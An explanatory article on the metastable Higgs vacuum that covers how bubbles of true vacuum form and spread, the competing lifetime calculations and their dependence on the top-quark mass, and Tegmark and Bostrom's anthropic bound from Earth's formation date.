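# The estimated lifetime of the metastable Higgs vacuum

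## How the Higgs vacuum could decay, and what its lifetime means

Vacuum decay is a hypothetical process in which empty space drops into a state of lower energy. It would start in one tiny region and spread at almost the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. The Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and of every force except gravity, allows this to happen if it remains correct at energies far beyond the reach of any experiment. Physicists can also use the theory to calculate the vacuum's expected lifetime. One commonly quoted figure is 10^139 years, while the universe is now about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Before such precise estimates existed, Coleman (1977), in *Fate of the false vacuum*, worked out how such a decay would proceed, and in 1982 Michael Turner and Frank Wilczek raised the possibility that our own vacuum could decay.

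### A valley that may not be the lowest

Physicists describe particles as ripples in fields that fill all of space. A vacuum is the state in which there are no ripples and every field is at its resting value. That value is zero for most fields, but about 246 GeV for the Higgs field. (GeV stands for gigaelectronvolt, a unit used here for energy, mass and field strength; a proton's mass is about 1 GeV.) Electrons, quarks and many other particles get their masses from this non-zero value. The present state of empty space, with the Higgs field at 246 GeV, is called the electroweak vacuum.

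A field rests at a value where a small change in either direction would increase its energy. On a graph of energy against field value, the Higgs field sits at the bottom of a valley. If there is a deeper valley beyond a ridge, the field is in a local minimum rather than the global one, and physicists call its state a false vacuum.

Whether the Higgs potential has a minimum deeper than the electroweak vacuum depends mostly on the quartic coupling λ. At field values far above 246 GeV, the energy density of space is close to λ/4 times the fourth power of the field. This energy density keeps rising with the field if λ is positive, but turns over and falls below that of the electroweak vacuum if λ is negative.

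However, λ changes with the energy at which it is measured, an effect called running, because fluctuations of all the other fields contribute to it by amounts that depend on that energy. For a very strong Higgs field, the relevant λ is the one at a correspondingly high energy. The measured mass of the Higgs boson, the particle that goes with the field, sets λ at about 0.13 at low energies. Buttazzo, Degrassi and colleagues (2013) explain in *Investigating the near-criticality of the Higgs boson* that, as the energy rises, the Higgs field's interactions with itself and with the carriers of the weak force mostly push λ up, while the top quark, the heaviest known particle, pushes it down. The top quark does this through a term equal to minus three times the fourth power of its coupling to the Higgs field. That coupling is proportional to the top quark's mass and is close to one at low energies,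 so this term outweighs the rest. Because the coupling is raised to the fourth power, a small change in the top quark's mass has a magnified effect.

With the measured masses, λ reaches zero at 9.92 × 10^9 GeV, according to Markkanen, Rajantie and Stopyra (2018) in *Cosmological Aspects of Higgs Vacuum Metastability*. One standard deviation of uncertainty in the inputs gives a range from about 10^9 to more than 2 × 10^11 GeV, and within three standard deviations λ might never turn negative. They estimate that the potential barrier peaks at a field value of about 5 × 10^10 GeV, roughly two hundred million times the present value. Above the crossing energy, λ falls only slowly because the top quark's coupling weakens with energy. Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017), in *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, found that λ reaches a minimum of −0.0138 at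 about 3 × 10^17 GeV.

All of this extrapolates far beyond the energies tested so far. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator, reaches about 10^4 GeV, a millionth of the energy at which λ changes sign. Undiscovered particles could keep λ positive and remove the danger. They could also make decay more likely, because new physics at an arbitrarily high energy can open new routes out of the vacuum, as Andreassen and colleagues point out. *Destroying the universe*, an online essay on whether anyone could set off the decay, gives the extrapolation about an 80% chance of holding, mainly because indirect searches have found so little sign of new physics at the energies in between. That is one person's judgement, and no evidence seems likely to settle the question soon.

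The vacuum could be stable, metastable or unstable. If it is stable, no lower-energy state exists and the decay rate is exactly zero. If it is metastable, a lower-energy state exists, but decay is slow enough that the vacuum should have lasted until today. If it is unstable, it should have decayed already. *False vacuum decay* (2022), a review of the subject, sets the boundary between metastable and unstable at one expected bubble of the new vacuum in the universe's history so far, counting only bubbles that could have reached us. The central measured values fall in the metastable range, close to its border with stability.

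### From a bubble to a collapse

A ball in a valley stays there unless something carries it over the ridge, but a quantum particle has a small chance of appearing on the far side of a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. This is called tunnelling. A field can also tunnel, starting in a small patch of space, and Coleman compared the process to boiling. In a superheated liquid, random motion produces tiny bubbles of vapour. The interior of a bubble releases energy in proportion to its volume, but its surface takes energy to form. In a small bubble, the surface takes more energy than the interior releases, so the bubble shrinks. Only a bubble above a critical size grows. In a false vacuum, the bubbles are produced by quantum fluctuations instead of heat.

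The critical bubble for the Higgs field is far smaller than a proton. *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues, 2024) gives its size as about 10^-33 metres, the length that corresponds to roughly 10^17 GeV. The bubble appears at rest with zero total energy, because the energy deficit inside exactly balances the energy in the wall.

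The wall then accelerates to nearly the speed of light, almost instantly on any everyday scale. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the first sign of the bubble would reach an observer just before the wall. The gap would be about the time light takes to cross the bubble's original radius, and Coleman concluded that there would be "essentially no warning".

Behind the wall, the Higgs field would be far stronger and many particles far heavier. According to Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)*, gravity would then overcome the forces holding them apart, and atoms would collapse. Coleman and De Luccia (1980), in *Gravitational effects on and of vacuum decay*, added gravity to the calculation and found that the space inside the bubble, which has negative energy density, is unstable. Slight disturbances are enough to make it collapse within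 microseconds or less, so new kinds of structure would be unlikely to arise there later.

Their argument assumed that the two vacua differ only slightly in energy, which lets one treat the wall as thin. They also could not exclude special values of that difference for which the collapse fails. Markkanen and colleagues report a later calculation that solves the equations inside the bubble directly and also ends in a singularity, a point at which the known laws of gravity break down. The collapse therefore looks better established than it did in 1980. It would not help anyone outside the bubble, because the bubble's total energy stays at zero as it grows and its own gravity therefore does not slow the wall.

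### How often bubbles form

The decay rate, γ, is the expected number of bubbles per unit volume per unit time. It has the form

γ = A · exp(−S)

S measures how hard the barrier is to cross. A patch of field could pass through the barrier along infinitely many routes, but each route's contribution to the decay rate falls exponentially with its difficulty, so the easiest route accounts for nearly all of the rate. To find it, physicists solve the field's equations with time as an imaginary number, which in effect turns the energy graph upside down, so that the valley becomes a hill. The solution is called the bounce because it rolls off the hill, turns round on the far side of what used to be the barrier and comes back. S is the action of the bounce, which is the field's energy added up over this whole path.

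The factor A accounts for the fluctuations of the Higgs field, the top quark and the weak force's carriers around the bounce, and it gives the decay rate its units. Markkanen and colleagues estimate A as the fourth power of the energy scale that corresponds to the bubble's size. They argue that an error in this estimate matters little because the decay rate depends much more strongly on the exponential.

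At the field values in question only the λ term counts, and the action takes a simple form:

S = 8π² / (3|λ|)

A λ barely below zero means a large action and a very slow decay. The bubble's size does not appear in the formula, so if λ were constant, bubbles of every size would have the same action. Because λ runs, the dominant bubbles are those whose size matches the energy at which λ is most negative. The formula is quite accurate. For one set of measured inputs, it gives an action of 1,804.5, while a full numerical solution quoted by Markkanen and colleagues gives 1,805.8 without gravity and 1,808.3 with it.

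Because S appears in an exponent, the result is extremely sensitive to λ. With λ = −0.0138, S is about 1,900 and exp(−S) is roughly 10^-826. If λ is 10% smaller in size, at −0.0124, S rises to just over 2,100 and the exponential shrinks by a further factor of 10^92. Errors in A matter much less. Baratella and colleagues found that earlier work had overcounted some of the fluctuations that enter A, and their correction changed γ by a factor of about a million.

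The vacuum is far from the threshold for instability. Markkanen and colleagues calculate that it would count as unstable only if S fell below about 540. By the formula above, that would require λ to reach about −0.05, more than three times as far below zero as its calculated minimum.

### Three different "lifetimes"

Writers turn γ into a lifetime in several ways, and the results can differ by hundreds of powers of ten. An invented rate makes this easier to see. Suppose that one bubble forms per cubic light-year every 10^800 years. (The rates that physicists have calculated lie on both sides of this figure.)

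The simplest quantity is the average wait for one bubble to form in a fixed volume V, which is 1/(γV). For a single cubic light-year, the wait is 10^800 years by assumption. Quanta Magazine quotes waits for a cubic gigaparsec, a cube about 3.3 billion light-years on each side. That volume holds about 3.5 × 10^28 cubic light-years, so the wait falls to about 3 × 10^771 years. Both waits depend on the chosen volume as well as on the vacuum.

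The fourth-root lifetime, τ = γ^(−1/4), avoids that choice. The rate γ is a number per volume per time, so it involves three dimensions of space and one of time. If one measures distance in light-years and time in years, the speed of light is one and γ has units of one over time to the fourth power, so taking the fourth root of 1/γ gives a time. A cube of space τ light-years on each side, watched for τ years, should produce one bubble on average. With the invented rate, τ is 10^200 years. Taking the root also reduces the sensitivity described above, so a factor of 10^92 in γ becomes a factor of 10^23 in τ.

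The remaining quantity, P, is the probability that a bubble has already formed in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which a signal at light speed could have reached us by now. A bubble that formed anywhere in this region would have reached us already. P is γ multiplied by the region's volume in space and time. Buttazzo and colleagues give this volume as about 0.15 divided by the fourth power of the universe's present expansion rate, or roughly 7 × 10^39 in cubic light-years times years. The invented rate then gives a P of about 10^-760. Strictly, the product is the expected number of bubbles, and *Vacuum decay constraints on the Higgs curvature coupling from inflation* (2020) gives the chance of having none as the exponential of minus that number. When the number is this small, the chance of at least one bubble is practically equal to it.

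None of the three is directly what most people mean by a lifetime, which is the time an observer would wait for a bubble to arrive. Coleman defined that time as the moment when γ times the size of the past light cone reaches about one. It depends on how the universe expands, and Buttazzo and colleagues calculated it for two futures. If dark energy, which now accelerates the expansion, switched off and matter alone governed the expansion, the past light cone would grow as the fourth power of time, and the wait would be close to τ. If the acceleration continues, distant regions drop permanently out of reach, and the light cone grows only in proportion to time. The wait is then the average for a fixed volume, with V set by the largest distance from which a bubble could ever arrive. For the invented rate, that is around 10^769 years, compared with 10^200 years for τ.

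## The calculated lifetime and its dependence on the top-quark mass

The widely quoted lifetime of 10^139 years is out of date. It is a fourth-root lifetime, γ^(−1/4), that Andreassen and colleagues published in March 2018. They raised it to 10^161 years two months later, after another group objected to parts of the method, and newer measurements of the top quark have increased it to about 10^227 years. This estimate is uncertain by fifty powers of ten or more, and the vacuum may instead be stable and never decay.

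### Adding up bubbles of every size

Calculating the decay rate requires adding up the contributions of all the bubbles that could form. If λ were constant, bubbles of every size would have the same action, so no size would be suppressed relative to the others and the sum would be infinite.

Physicists expected the running of λ to remove this infinity by favouring bubbles of one size, but they had trouble showing this mathematically. They normally calculate quantum corrections from largest to smallest, starting with the "one-loop" corrections, and drop those that are small enough. The infinity already appears at one loop, and it was unclear how smaller corrections could remove it. Andreassen and colleagues found a series of higher-order corrections that become larger than the one-loop result once they are added up over bubble sizes. They summed the whole series and got a finite total.

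The Higgs field's ordinary mass should be negligible at 10^17 GeV, but adding even a tiny mass to the equations leaves them with no bounce solution, which seems to imply that the vacuum cannot decay. The three physicists showed that the field can still tunnel through the barrier along other paths. For the measured Higgs mass, they constructed a path whose action differs from the simple formula's value by about one part in 10^28.

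The numerical result uses a top-quark pole mass of 173.1 ± 0.6 GeV, a Higgs mass of 125.09 ± 0.24 GeV and a strong coupling, α_s, of 0.1181 ± 0.0011. The pole mass is the theoretically defined mass that the calculation needs. The strong coupling measures the strength of the strong nuclear force, which weakens the top quark's coupling to the Higgs field as the energy rises and so limits how far λ falls. A larger α_s therefore lengthens the vacuum's lifetime, while a heavier top quark shortens it.

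With these inputs, exp(−S) is 10^-826. Multiplying this by the fourth power of the bubble's energy scale (10^70 GeV^4) and by the contribution from fluctuations around the bounce (10^73) gives a γ of 10^-683 GeV^4, or a lifetime of 10^139 years. The carriers of the weak force account for about half of the 73 powers of ten from the fluctuations. The 68% confidence range for the lifetime is 10^88 to 10^291 years, and with 95% confidence it exceeds 10^58 years.

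### Why 10^161 years also appears

In May 2018, Andreassen and colleagues posted a revised version of the paper, in which they calculated a lifetime of 10^161 years, or more than 10^65 years at 95% confidence. Their decay rate fell to 10^-773 GeV^4, and their probability that a bubble has already formed in our past light cone fell from 10^-516 to 10^-606.

The change probably goes back to Chigusa, Moroi and Shoji (2017), in *State-of-the-Art Calculation of the Decay Rate of Electroweak Vacuum*. They were working on the same problem at the same time and obtained 10^-718 GeV^4 from the same central values. In a "Note Added" to their paper, they listed three disagreements with the other team. Two concern how to subtract the infinite parts of the fluctuations of the weak force's carriers. The third is the volume of SU(2), the symmetry group of the weak force, which enters because the bounce can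 point in any direction within that group. The other team used 16π² for this volume in the journal version of their paper, while Chigusa and colleagues used 2π². These values differ by only a factor of eight, so nearly all of the disagreement must come from the subtractions.

Together, the three points had made the rival γ about 65 powers of ten larger. The two groups also summed over bubble sizes and chose the energy scale differently, which made the rival γ about 33 powers of ten smaller. Chigusa and colleagues counted these differences in method as a theoretical uncertainty, not as a mistake by either group. The net difference of 32 powers of ten is close to the actual gap of 35 between the two results.

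Yutaro Shoji, one of the three objectors, checked the first version and suggested corrections, according to the revised paper's acknowledgments. The objections therefore probably explain most of the revision, although they account for only 65 of the 90 powers of ten by which γ changed. The journal does not seem to have published an erratum, so its version still gives 10^139 years. Harvard University's notice of the result, *The Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, gives the same figure. For the 2017 inputs, 10^161 years is the better figure.

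### Later results in common units

In *Decay Rate of Electroweak Vacuum in the Standard Model and Beyond* (2018), Chigusa, Moroi and Shoji replaced much of their numerical work with exact formulas and released ELVAS, a program that evaluates them. Their new decay rate was 10^-582 bubbles per billion years per cubic gigaparsec. In December 2024, Baratella and colleagues ran a corrected version of the program on newer measurements and obtained 10^-871 in the same units.

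One bubble per billion years per cubic gigaparsec is about 10^-37.5 bubbles per year per cubic light-year. A published rate of 10^-871 therefore becomes 10^-908.5, and raising this to the power -1/4 gives a τ of about 10^227 years. In the table, an asterisk marks a conversion that does not appear in the paper.

| Calculation | Published rate γ | γ per billion years per cubic gigaparsec | τ in years |
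|---|---|---|---|
| Andreassen and colleagues, journal version, March 2018 | 10^-683 GeV^4 | 10^-519 * | 10^139 |
| Andreassen and colleagues, revised version, May 2018 | 10^-773 GeV^4 | 10^-609 * | 10^161 |
| Chigusa and colleagues, 2017 | 10^-718 GeV^4 | 10^-554 | 10^148 * |
| Chigusa and colleagues, 2018 | as in the next column | 10^-582 | 10^155 * |
| Baratella and colleagues, December 2024 | as in the next column | 10^-871 | 10^227 * |

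The revised figure of 10^161 agrees well with the 10^155 of Chigusa and colleagues by the standards of this subject. The two groups seriously disagreed at first, but their values of γ ended up within 27 powers of ten of each other, less than the 33 that Chigusa and colleagues had attributed to differences of method.

Between 2018 and 2024, the calculated value of γ fell by a factor of 10²⁸⁹. The correction by Baratella and colleagues cannot explain this drop, because it raises γ. It concerns the number of transverse fluctuations of the weak force's carriers at each angular momentum j. Earlier authors had counted (j+1)² of each transverse type, but the right number is j(j+2), which is one fewer. Wang and Bian (2026), in *Vacuum Decay Rate in D-dimensional Electroweak theories*, derived a count for any number of dimensions, and in four dimensions it agrees with the corrected one.

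With the new measurements and the old count, γ would be 10^-877. The correction raises γ to 10^-871, which shortens τ from about 10^229 to 10^227 years. Almost all of the shift since 2018 therefore comes from the new measurements, mainly that of the top mass, which was 173.1 GeV in the 2017 calculations and is 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV in the new one. The Higgs mass (125.20 GeV) and α_s (0.1180) hardly changed.

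The Jožef Stefan Institute's *The Standard Model lifetime is slightly shorter* gives another figure, 10^790 years, down from 10^794. This appears to be the average wait for one bubble in a cubic gigaparsec, and it corresponds to a τ of about 10^205 years. The paper's figure probably reflects earlier inputs, since the December 2024 rate implies a wait of 10^880 years for the same volume.

### What one standard error is worth

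In the calculation by Baratella and colleagues, raising the top-quark mass by one standard error (0.29 GeV) increases γ by 175 powers of ten, and lowering it by the same amount decreases γ by 253. This uncertainty alone gives τ a range of about 10^183 to 10^290 years. The uncertainty in the strong coupling, α_s, now has an even larger effect. Its standard error of 0.0009 changes γ by 209 powers of ten towards faster decay or 330 towards slower decay, so τ ranges from about 10^175 to 10^310 years. The error in the Higgs mass changes γ by only 35 to 37 powers of ten.

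Andreassen and colleagues had a top-mass error twice as large, 0.6 GeV, but in their journal version it moved γ by similar amounts, 162 and 279 powers of ten. Better measurements have therefore not reduced the uncertainty in the lifetime, because the lower top mass has also brought the minimum of λ closer to zero. The action is inversely proportional to |λ|, so the same change in λ has more effect there. If the minimum moves from −0.0138 to −0.0128, exp(−S) shrinks by 65 powers of ten, but if it moves from −0.0100 to −0.0090, exp(−S) shrinks by 127. This also explains why the error bars are longer on the side of slow decay, since a slightly lighter top quark would make the lifetime infinite.

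Some of the uncertainty is theoretical. Physicists must first convert measured masses into the couplings that the equations use, and Andreassen and colleagues found that this conversion alone could shift γ by 61 to 102 powers of ten. Baratella and colleagues put their theoretical uncertainty at only about three powers of ten, but they varied only the energy scale at which they evaluated the bounce, so their total error is probably larger than they state.

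Even so, decay remains very unlikely. In 2017, Chigusa and colleagues varied the Higgs mass, the top mass and α_s by up to two standard errors each. They used a top-mass error of 1.1 GeV, almost four times the one Baratella and colleagues used, and found a maximum decay rate of 10^-68 per billion years per cubic gigaparsec. At that rate, the chance that a bubble would have reached us by now is around 10^-65.

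### Is the vacuum metastable at all?

With the other inputs fixed, Andreassen and colleagues found that the vacuum is metastable if the top-quark pole mass is between 171.18 and 177.68 GeV. Below this range the vacuum is stable, and above it the vacuum should have decayed already. The value of 172.57 GeV is 1.4 GeV above the lower limit and 5.1 GeV below the upper limit, so stability is a serious possibility within the Standard Model but instability is not.

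In 2018, the same authors calculated that the data excluded absolute stability at 2.48 standard deviations, or 99.3% confidence. They estimated that reducing the top-mass error to 0.25 GeV would raise this to three standard deviations, if nothing else changed. The smallest errors are now close to 0.25 GeV, but the central value has moved towards the border of stability, and physicists disagree about what the most precise experiments measure.

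A top quark decays after about 5 × 10^-25 seconds. Experimenters reconstruct it from its decay products and compare the result with simulated collisions, adjusting the top mass in the simulation until the two match. The most precise single measurement of this kind, by the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, gave 171.77 ± 0.37 GeV. A combination of earlier data from CMS and ATLAS, another experiment there, gave 172.52 ± 0.33 GeV. Baer and Barger (2026), in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, point out that both numbers are settings of a simulation program, and that quantum field theory does not define such a mass. In one calibration, the simulation mass differed from the pole mass by 0.6 to 0.9 GeV, two or three times the quoted errors.

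If the pole mass is the lower of the two, the calculated lifetime is much longer. Reducing the top mass used by Baratella and colleagues by 0.6 GeV would increase τ by a factor of more than 10^120, and reducing it by 0.9 GeV would bring it to within 0.5 GeV of the stable region.

Experimenters can avoid the simulation mass by inferring the pole mass from how often collisions produce top quarks, but this is less precise. The Particle Data Group, which compiles the field's reference values, averages such results to 172.1 ± 0.6 GeV. CMS obtained 170.5 ± 0.8 GeV by studying pairs of top quarks, many of them produced close to the minimum energy needed. Near that minimum, a top quark and its antiparticle attract each other strongly and briefly form a loosely bound state called toponium. CMS omitted this attraction and some related corrections, and estimated that including them would raise its value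 by about 1 GeV. A separate analysis by Ball, ter Hoeve and Stegeman included toponium and found 172.81 ± 0.26 GeV.

Baer and Barger compare these values with a recent estimate that the vacuum is stable if the pole mass is below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. The Particle Data Group's average and the CMS value both lie within about one standard deviation of that limit, while the value from Ball and his colleagues lies about 2.6 standard deviations above it. Whether the vacuum appears stable therefore depends on which determination one trusts. The toponium analysis treats the physics near the threshold better, and it favours metastability, but it is a single result. Bosse, Hiller and colleagues (2026), in *Constraining the real singlet extension of the SM*, use a pole mass of 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV and conclude, rightly it seems, that the data cannot yet rule out stability. A future electron-positron collider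 could measure the top mass to a few hundredths of a GeV by scanning the energies at which top pairs first appear, and the error in α_s would then be the main uncertainty.

### What the calculation leaves out

All of these lifetimes assume no undiscovered particles and no unexpected gravitational effects. Ordinary gravity makes little difference, since Markkanen and colleagues quote a small increase in the action that slows the decay by a factor of only about twelve.

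Unknown physics could matter far more. Chigusa and colleagues found that the field at the centre of the most important bubbles reaches about 10^18 GeV, where nobody knows the right theory. This is roughly a tenth of the Planck scale, the energy at which quantum effects of gravity should become strong. *The lifetime of the electroweak vacuum and sensitivity to Planck scale physics* (Branchina, Messina and Sher, 2014) follows up a problem that Branchina and Messina had raised earlier and shows that physics near the Planck scale can change the lifetime drastically, even though the potential already turns over at about 10^11 GeV. Particle physicists can usually ignore physics at much higher energies because its effects at lower energies are tiny. Tunnelling is an exception because a single easier route is enough to dominate the decay rate.

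New physics can shorten the vacuum's lifetime more easily than it can make the vacuum stable. To remove the deeper minimum, it has to raise the field's energy before the drop can supply the energy for a bubble, and Andreassen and colleagues estimate that it would have to set in at around 10^13 GeV. Physics that shortens the lifetime has no such limit, and they conclude that there is no sensible way to estimate a lower bound on the lifetime once new physics is allowed. The published error bars cover only the measured inputs and the approximations, so the bound of "more than 10^65 years with 95% confidence" applies only to the Standard Model.

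A stabilising particle could still be quite ordinary. Bosse and colleagues studied adding one new particle that is unaffected by the Standard Model's forces and interacts directly only with the Higgs field. Its effect on the running of λ is proportional to the square of its coupling to the Higgs, so it always raises λ. A coupling of 0.2 moves the border of the stable region close to the central measured values, and a coupling of 0.6 makes the vacuum stable by a margin of five standard deviations. The upgraded Large Hadron Collider will be able to search much of the model's allowed parameter range.

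Black holes might speed up the decay. Bubbles in a superheated liquid form most easily around specks of dust, and in 2015 Burda, Gregory and Moss argued that a very small black hole could have the same effect on the Higgs field. By their calculation, a black hole in the last stages of evaporation would be more likely to trigger vacuum decay than to finish evaporating. Black holes made from stars are far too large for this, so the only candidates are hypothetical ones that formed just after the Big Bang and were light enough to have evaporated by now. If the calculation is right, even one of these in our past light cone should have ended the present vacuum, so either there were none or the vacuum is not metastable.

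However, the calculation may well be wrong. It treats the black hole as sitting in a bath of radiation at its own temperature, whereas a real one radiates into cold, nearly empty space. Shkerin and Sibiryakov (2021) compared the two situations in a simplified model with one dimension of space and found that decay is exponentially slower around the realistic black hole. Their model still allowed fast decay around very hot black holes, but they attributed this to the simplification. Strumia (2022) concluded that black holes do not cause fast decay of the Higgs vacuum, and Geller and Telem (2026) also argued against the effect.

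## Tegmark and Bostrom's bound from the date of Earth's formation

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) derived a lower limit on the vacuum's lifetime without using any particle theory. They concluded from the date of Earth's formation, with 99.9% confidence, that vacuum decay reaches a given place less than once per billion years on average. A billion years is far less than 10^227 years, but this limit would still hold if new particles were discovered.

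### Why survival proves little

Tegmark and Bostrom argue that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years does not show that planet-destroying catastrophes are rare. Observers can exist only on planets that have not been destroyed, so they all find an unbroken past, however common such catastrophes are. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised each cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years, a few lucky places would last long enough to produce observers. Those observers would see the same long history as we do, but their chances of surviving much longer would be poor.

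For most catastrophes, we can avoid the bias by looking at objects whose destruction would have left us alive. Some people feared that particle accelerators might create a microscopic black hole or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. If these objects often destroyed planets or stars, astronomers should see the results, but the other planets of the solar system are intact and many stars are over 10 billion years old. A chain reaction spreading through space at less than the speed of light would also be visible, as a growing dark sphere. Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, because the bubble arrives with the light that would reveal it.

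The same bias affects a well-known argument that accelerators cannot trigger vacuum decay. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles that travel through space, sometimes collide with far more energy than any machine can supply. Hut recalls in *Vacuum Stability* that they found many collisions with energies of up to 10^11 GeV had taken place in our past light cone, apparently without harm. They estimated about 100,000. *Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes* (2018) repeats the calculation with newer data and gets only a few thousand, because the most energetic cosmic rays are rarer than Hut and Rees assumed. In *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, Strumia (2023) thinks the true number is probably tens of orders of magnitude higher, since most such collisions would happen near the sources of the cosmic rays rather than in open space.

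Brookhaven National Laboratory relied on this reasoning when it reviewed the safety of its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000) estimated that 10^47 comparable collisions between iron nuclei had occurred in our past light cone, against 2 × 10^11 collisions planned for RHIC over ten years. They divided the second number by the first and put the chance of triggering vacuum decay below 2 × 10^-36. For gold nuclei, which are much rarer in cosmic rays, they got an upper bound of 2 × 10^-26.

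Counting cosmic rays more accurately would not fix this argument. Suppose that one collision in 10^45 triggered vacuum decay. Past light cones would then contain an average of 100 such collisions, and only about 4 in 10^44 would contain none. Every observer would have one of these rare light cones, count 10^47 harmless collisions, and calculate the same low risk. Physicists still use the argument. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) infers from "the continued existence of the Universe" that cosmic rays do not produce vacuum bubbles, and *Destroying the universe* uses the same reasoning.

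Strumia gives a better reason for confidence, because it does not depend on our survival. To push the Higgs field over its barrier, a collision would have to create about a thousand overlapping Higgs bosons. He calculates that this is exponentially unlikely even at extreme energies, with odds comparable to those of spontaneous decay. His calculation assumes the Standard Model, so it cannot rule out a trigger involving unknown physics.

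### Deriving the limit

Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, but this does not determine when the planet formed. If catastrophes were frequent, most places would be destroyed early, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed soon after the Big Bang. Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly late if such catastrophes were common.

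Tegmark and Bostrom assume that catastrophes reach any given place at a constant average rate of 1/T, where T is the average time before one arrives. The probability that the place survives for a time t is then exp(−t/T).

They also need f(t), the rate at which habitable planets formed at each time t after the Big Bang. They took it from *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life* (Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson, 2004), which simulates the history of the Milky Way. Few habitable planets form early on, because stars must first produce the heavy elements that make up rocky planets, and frequent supernovae make the crowded inner galaxy dangerous for several billion years. Lineweaver and colleagues also required about 4 billion years for complex life to evolve. With that requirement, 75% of the suitable stars are older than the Sun, compared with only about 30% without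 it. Tegmark and Bostrom's derivation requires the planet-formation history without this requirement, because it treats the time for evolution separately.

The last premise is that we are typical observers, as if we were a random sample of all observers in the universe. Typical observers should not expect to live on a planet that formed exceptionally late.

Suppose that observers appear a time s after their planet forms. Nobody knows how s varies from planet to planet, but Tegmark and Bostrom assume that it does not depend on the formation date. The place must survive from the Big Bang until the observers appear, a total time of t + s, and the probability of this splits into two factors:

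exp(−(t + s)/T) = exp(−t/T) · exp(−s/T)

Averaging the second factor over all possible values of s gives some unknown number, but this number is the same for every formation date. It therefore cancels when one compares early planets with late ones. The share of observers who live on planets formed at time t is proportional to

f(t) · exp(−t/T)

For example, if T is 1 billion years, a planet that formed at 9.1 billion years has about 60 times less weight than one that formed at 5 billion years, because exp(4.1) is about 60. The factor is 1.5 if T is 10 billion years, and 1.04 if T is 100 billion years. The formation date can therefore rule out a short T, but it cannot distinguish 100 billion years from 10^227 years.

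Tegmark and Bostrom calculated, for each T, what share of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth or later. The share falls to 5% when T is 2.5 billion years, to 1% at 1.6 billion and to 0.1% at 1.1 billion. They treat these values of T as lower limits at 95%, 99% and 99.9% confidence. The last two columns of the table give the risk implied by each limit.

| Confidence | T is longer than | Highest yearly risk allowed | Highest risk allowed over the next billion years |
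|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4 × 10^-10 | 33% |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 6 × 10^-10 | 46% |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 9 × 10^-10 | 60% |

The limits exclude a high risk per year or per century, but as the last column shows, they are compatible with a substantial risk over a billion years. The paper therefore overstates this result when it concludes that such a catastrophe is highly unlikely during the next billion years.

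### Which catastrophes the limit covers

The limit applies only to exogenous catastrophes, whose frequency does not depend on human activity, that permanently sterilise a planet. Tegmark and Bostrom first presented it as a general limit on all such catastrophes. Adrian Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that this was a fundamental error.

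An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. The planet's probability of surviving until observers appear is therefore exp(−s/T), where s is the time from its formation to their appearance. This probability doesn't depend on when the planet formed, so early and late planets are equally likely to produce observers, and T cannot be inferred from Earth's formation date. Kent argued that the factor exp(−t/T) would be correct only if the catastrophe could prevent a planet from forming as effectively as it could destroy one later. This is not true of black holes, strangelets, asteroids or supernovae.

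The argument from Earth's formation date works for vacuum decay because a bubble that swept through our region 10 billion years ago would have destroyed the gas from which the Sun and Earth later formed. The region therefore had to survive from the Big Bang onwards. In a revised version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for spotting loopholes. They used the survival of planets and old stars to limit the risk from black holes and strangelets, and Earth's formation date to limit the risk from vacuum decay. Kent's objection therefore defeats the general claim, but not the limit on vacuum decay.

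### How well the other premises hold

A constant T is a cautious assumption for spontaneous decay. The astrophysicist Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out to Tegmark and Bostrom that the danger to a given place grows with its past light cone, and therefore as the fourth power of time until dark energy dominates the expansion. The probability of survival is then exp(−(t/T)⁴), which falls much more abruptly. With a T of 5 billion years, a planet formed at 9.1 billion years is about 2.3 times less likely to survive than one formed at 5 billion under the original formula, and about 20,000 times less likely under the new one.

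The time s no longer cancels in this version, because the fourth power of t + s does not split into separate factors. However, any delay before observers appear disadvantages planets that form late even more, so leaving s out can only weaken the limit. Tegmark and Bostrom used the simple exponential for their published figures and mentioned the sharper one as an improvement.

The planet-formation history is less certain. Tegmark and Bostrom thought its assumptions could change their results by about 20%, but it describes only the Milky Way's disc, and later models differ from it considerably. *The Age Distribution of Potential Intelligent Life in the Milky Way* (2015) finds that a similar share of suitable stars, about 77%, are older than the Sun, but that these stars are older by 3.13 billion years on average. Lineweaver and colleagues had found an average difference of about 1 billion years.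 *Habitability on local, Galactic and cosmological scales* (2019) compares Lineweaver and colleagues' habitable zone with Nikos Prantzos's. Prantzos's zone covers the whole disc today if his model allows no time for complex life to evolve, but the two zones are much closer when both models allow that time.

If more planets formed early, the limit would be stronger, since Earth's formation at 9.1 billion years would be even more unusual in a universe with frequent catastrophes. The limit would be weaker if habitable planets were very rare until shortly before Earth formed, or if later planets were more likely to produce observers, because either would explain Earth's late formation without reference to catastrophes. None of these later histories supports either possibility, so the limit looks sound to within a small factor.

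The typicality premise is more controversial. It also supports the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end fairly soon because we would otherwise be unusually early among all the humans who will ever live. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends such reasoning and concludes that the yearly risk of global catastrophe exceeds 0.2%. Many people would take that conclusion as a reason to distrust the premise.

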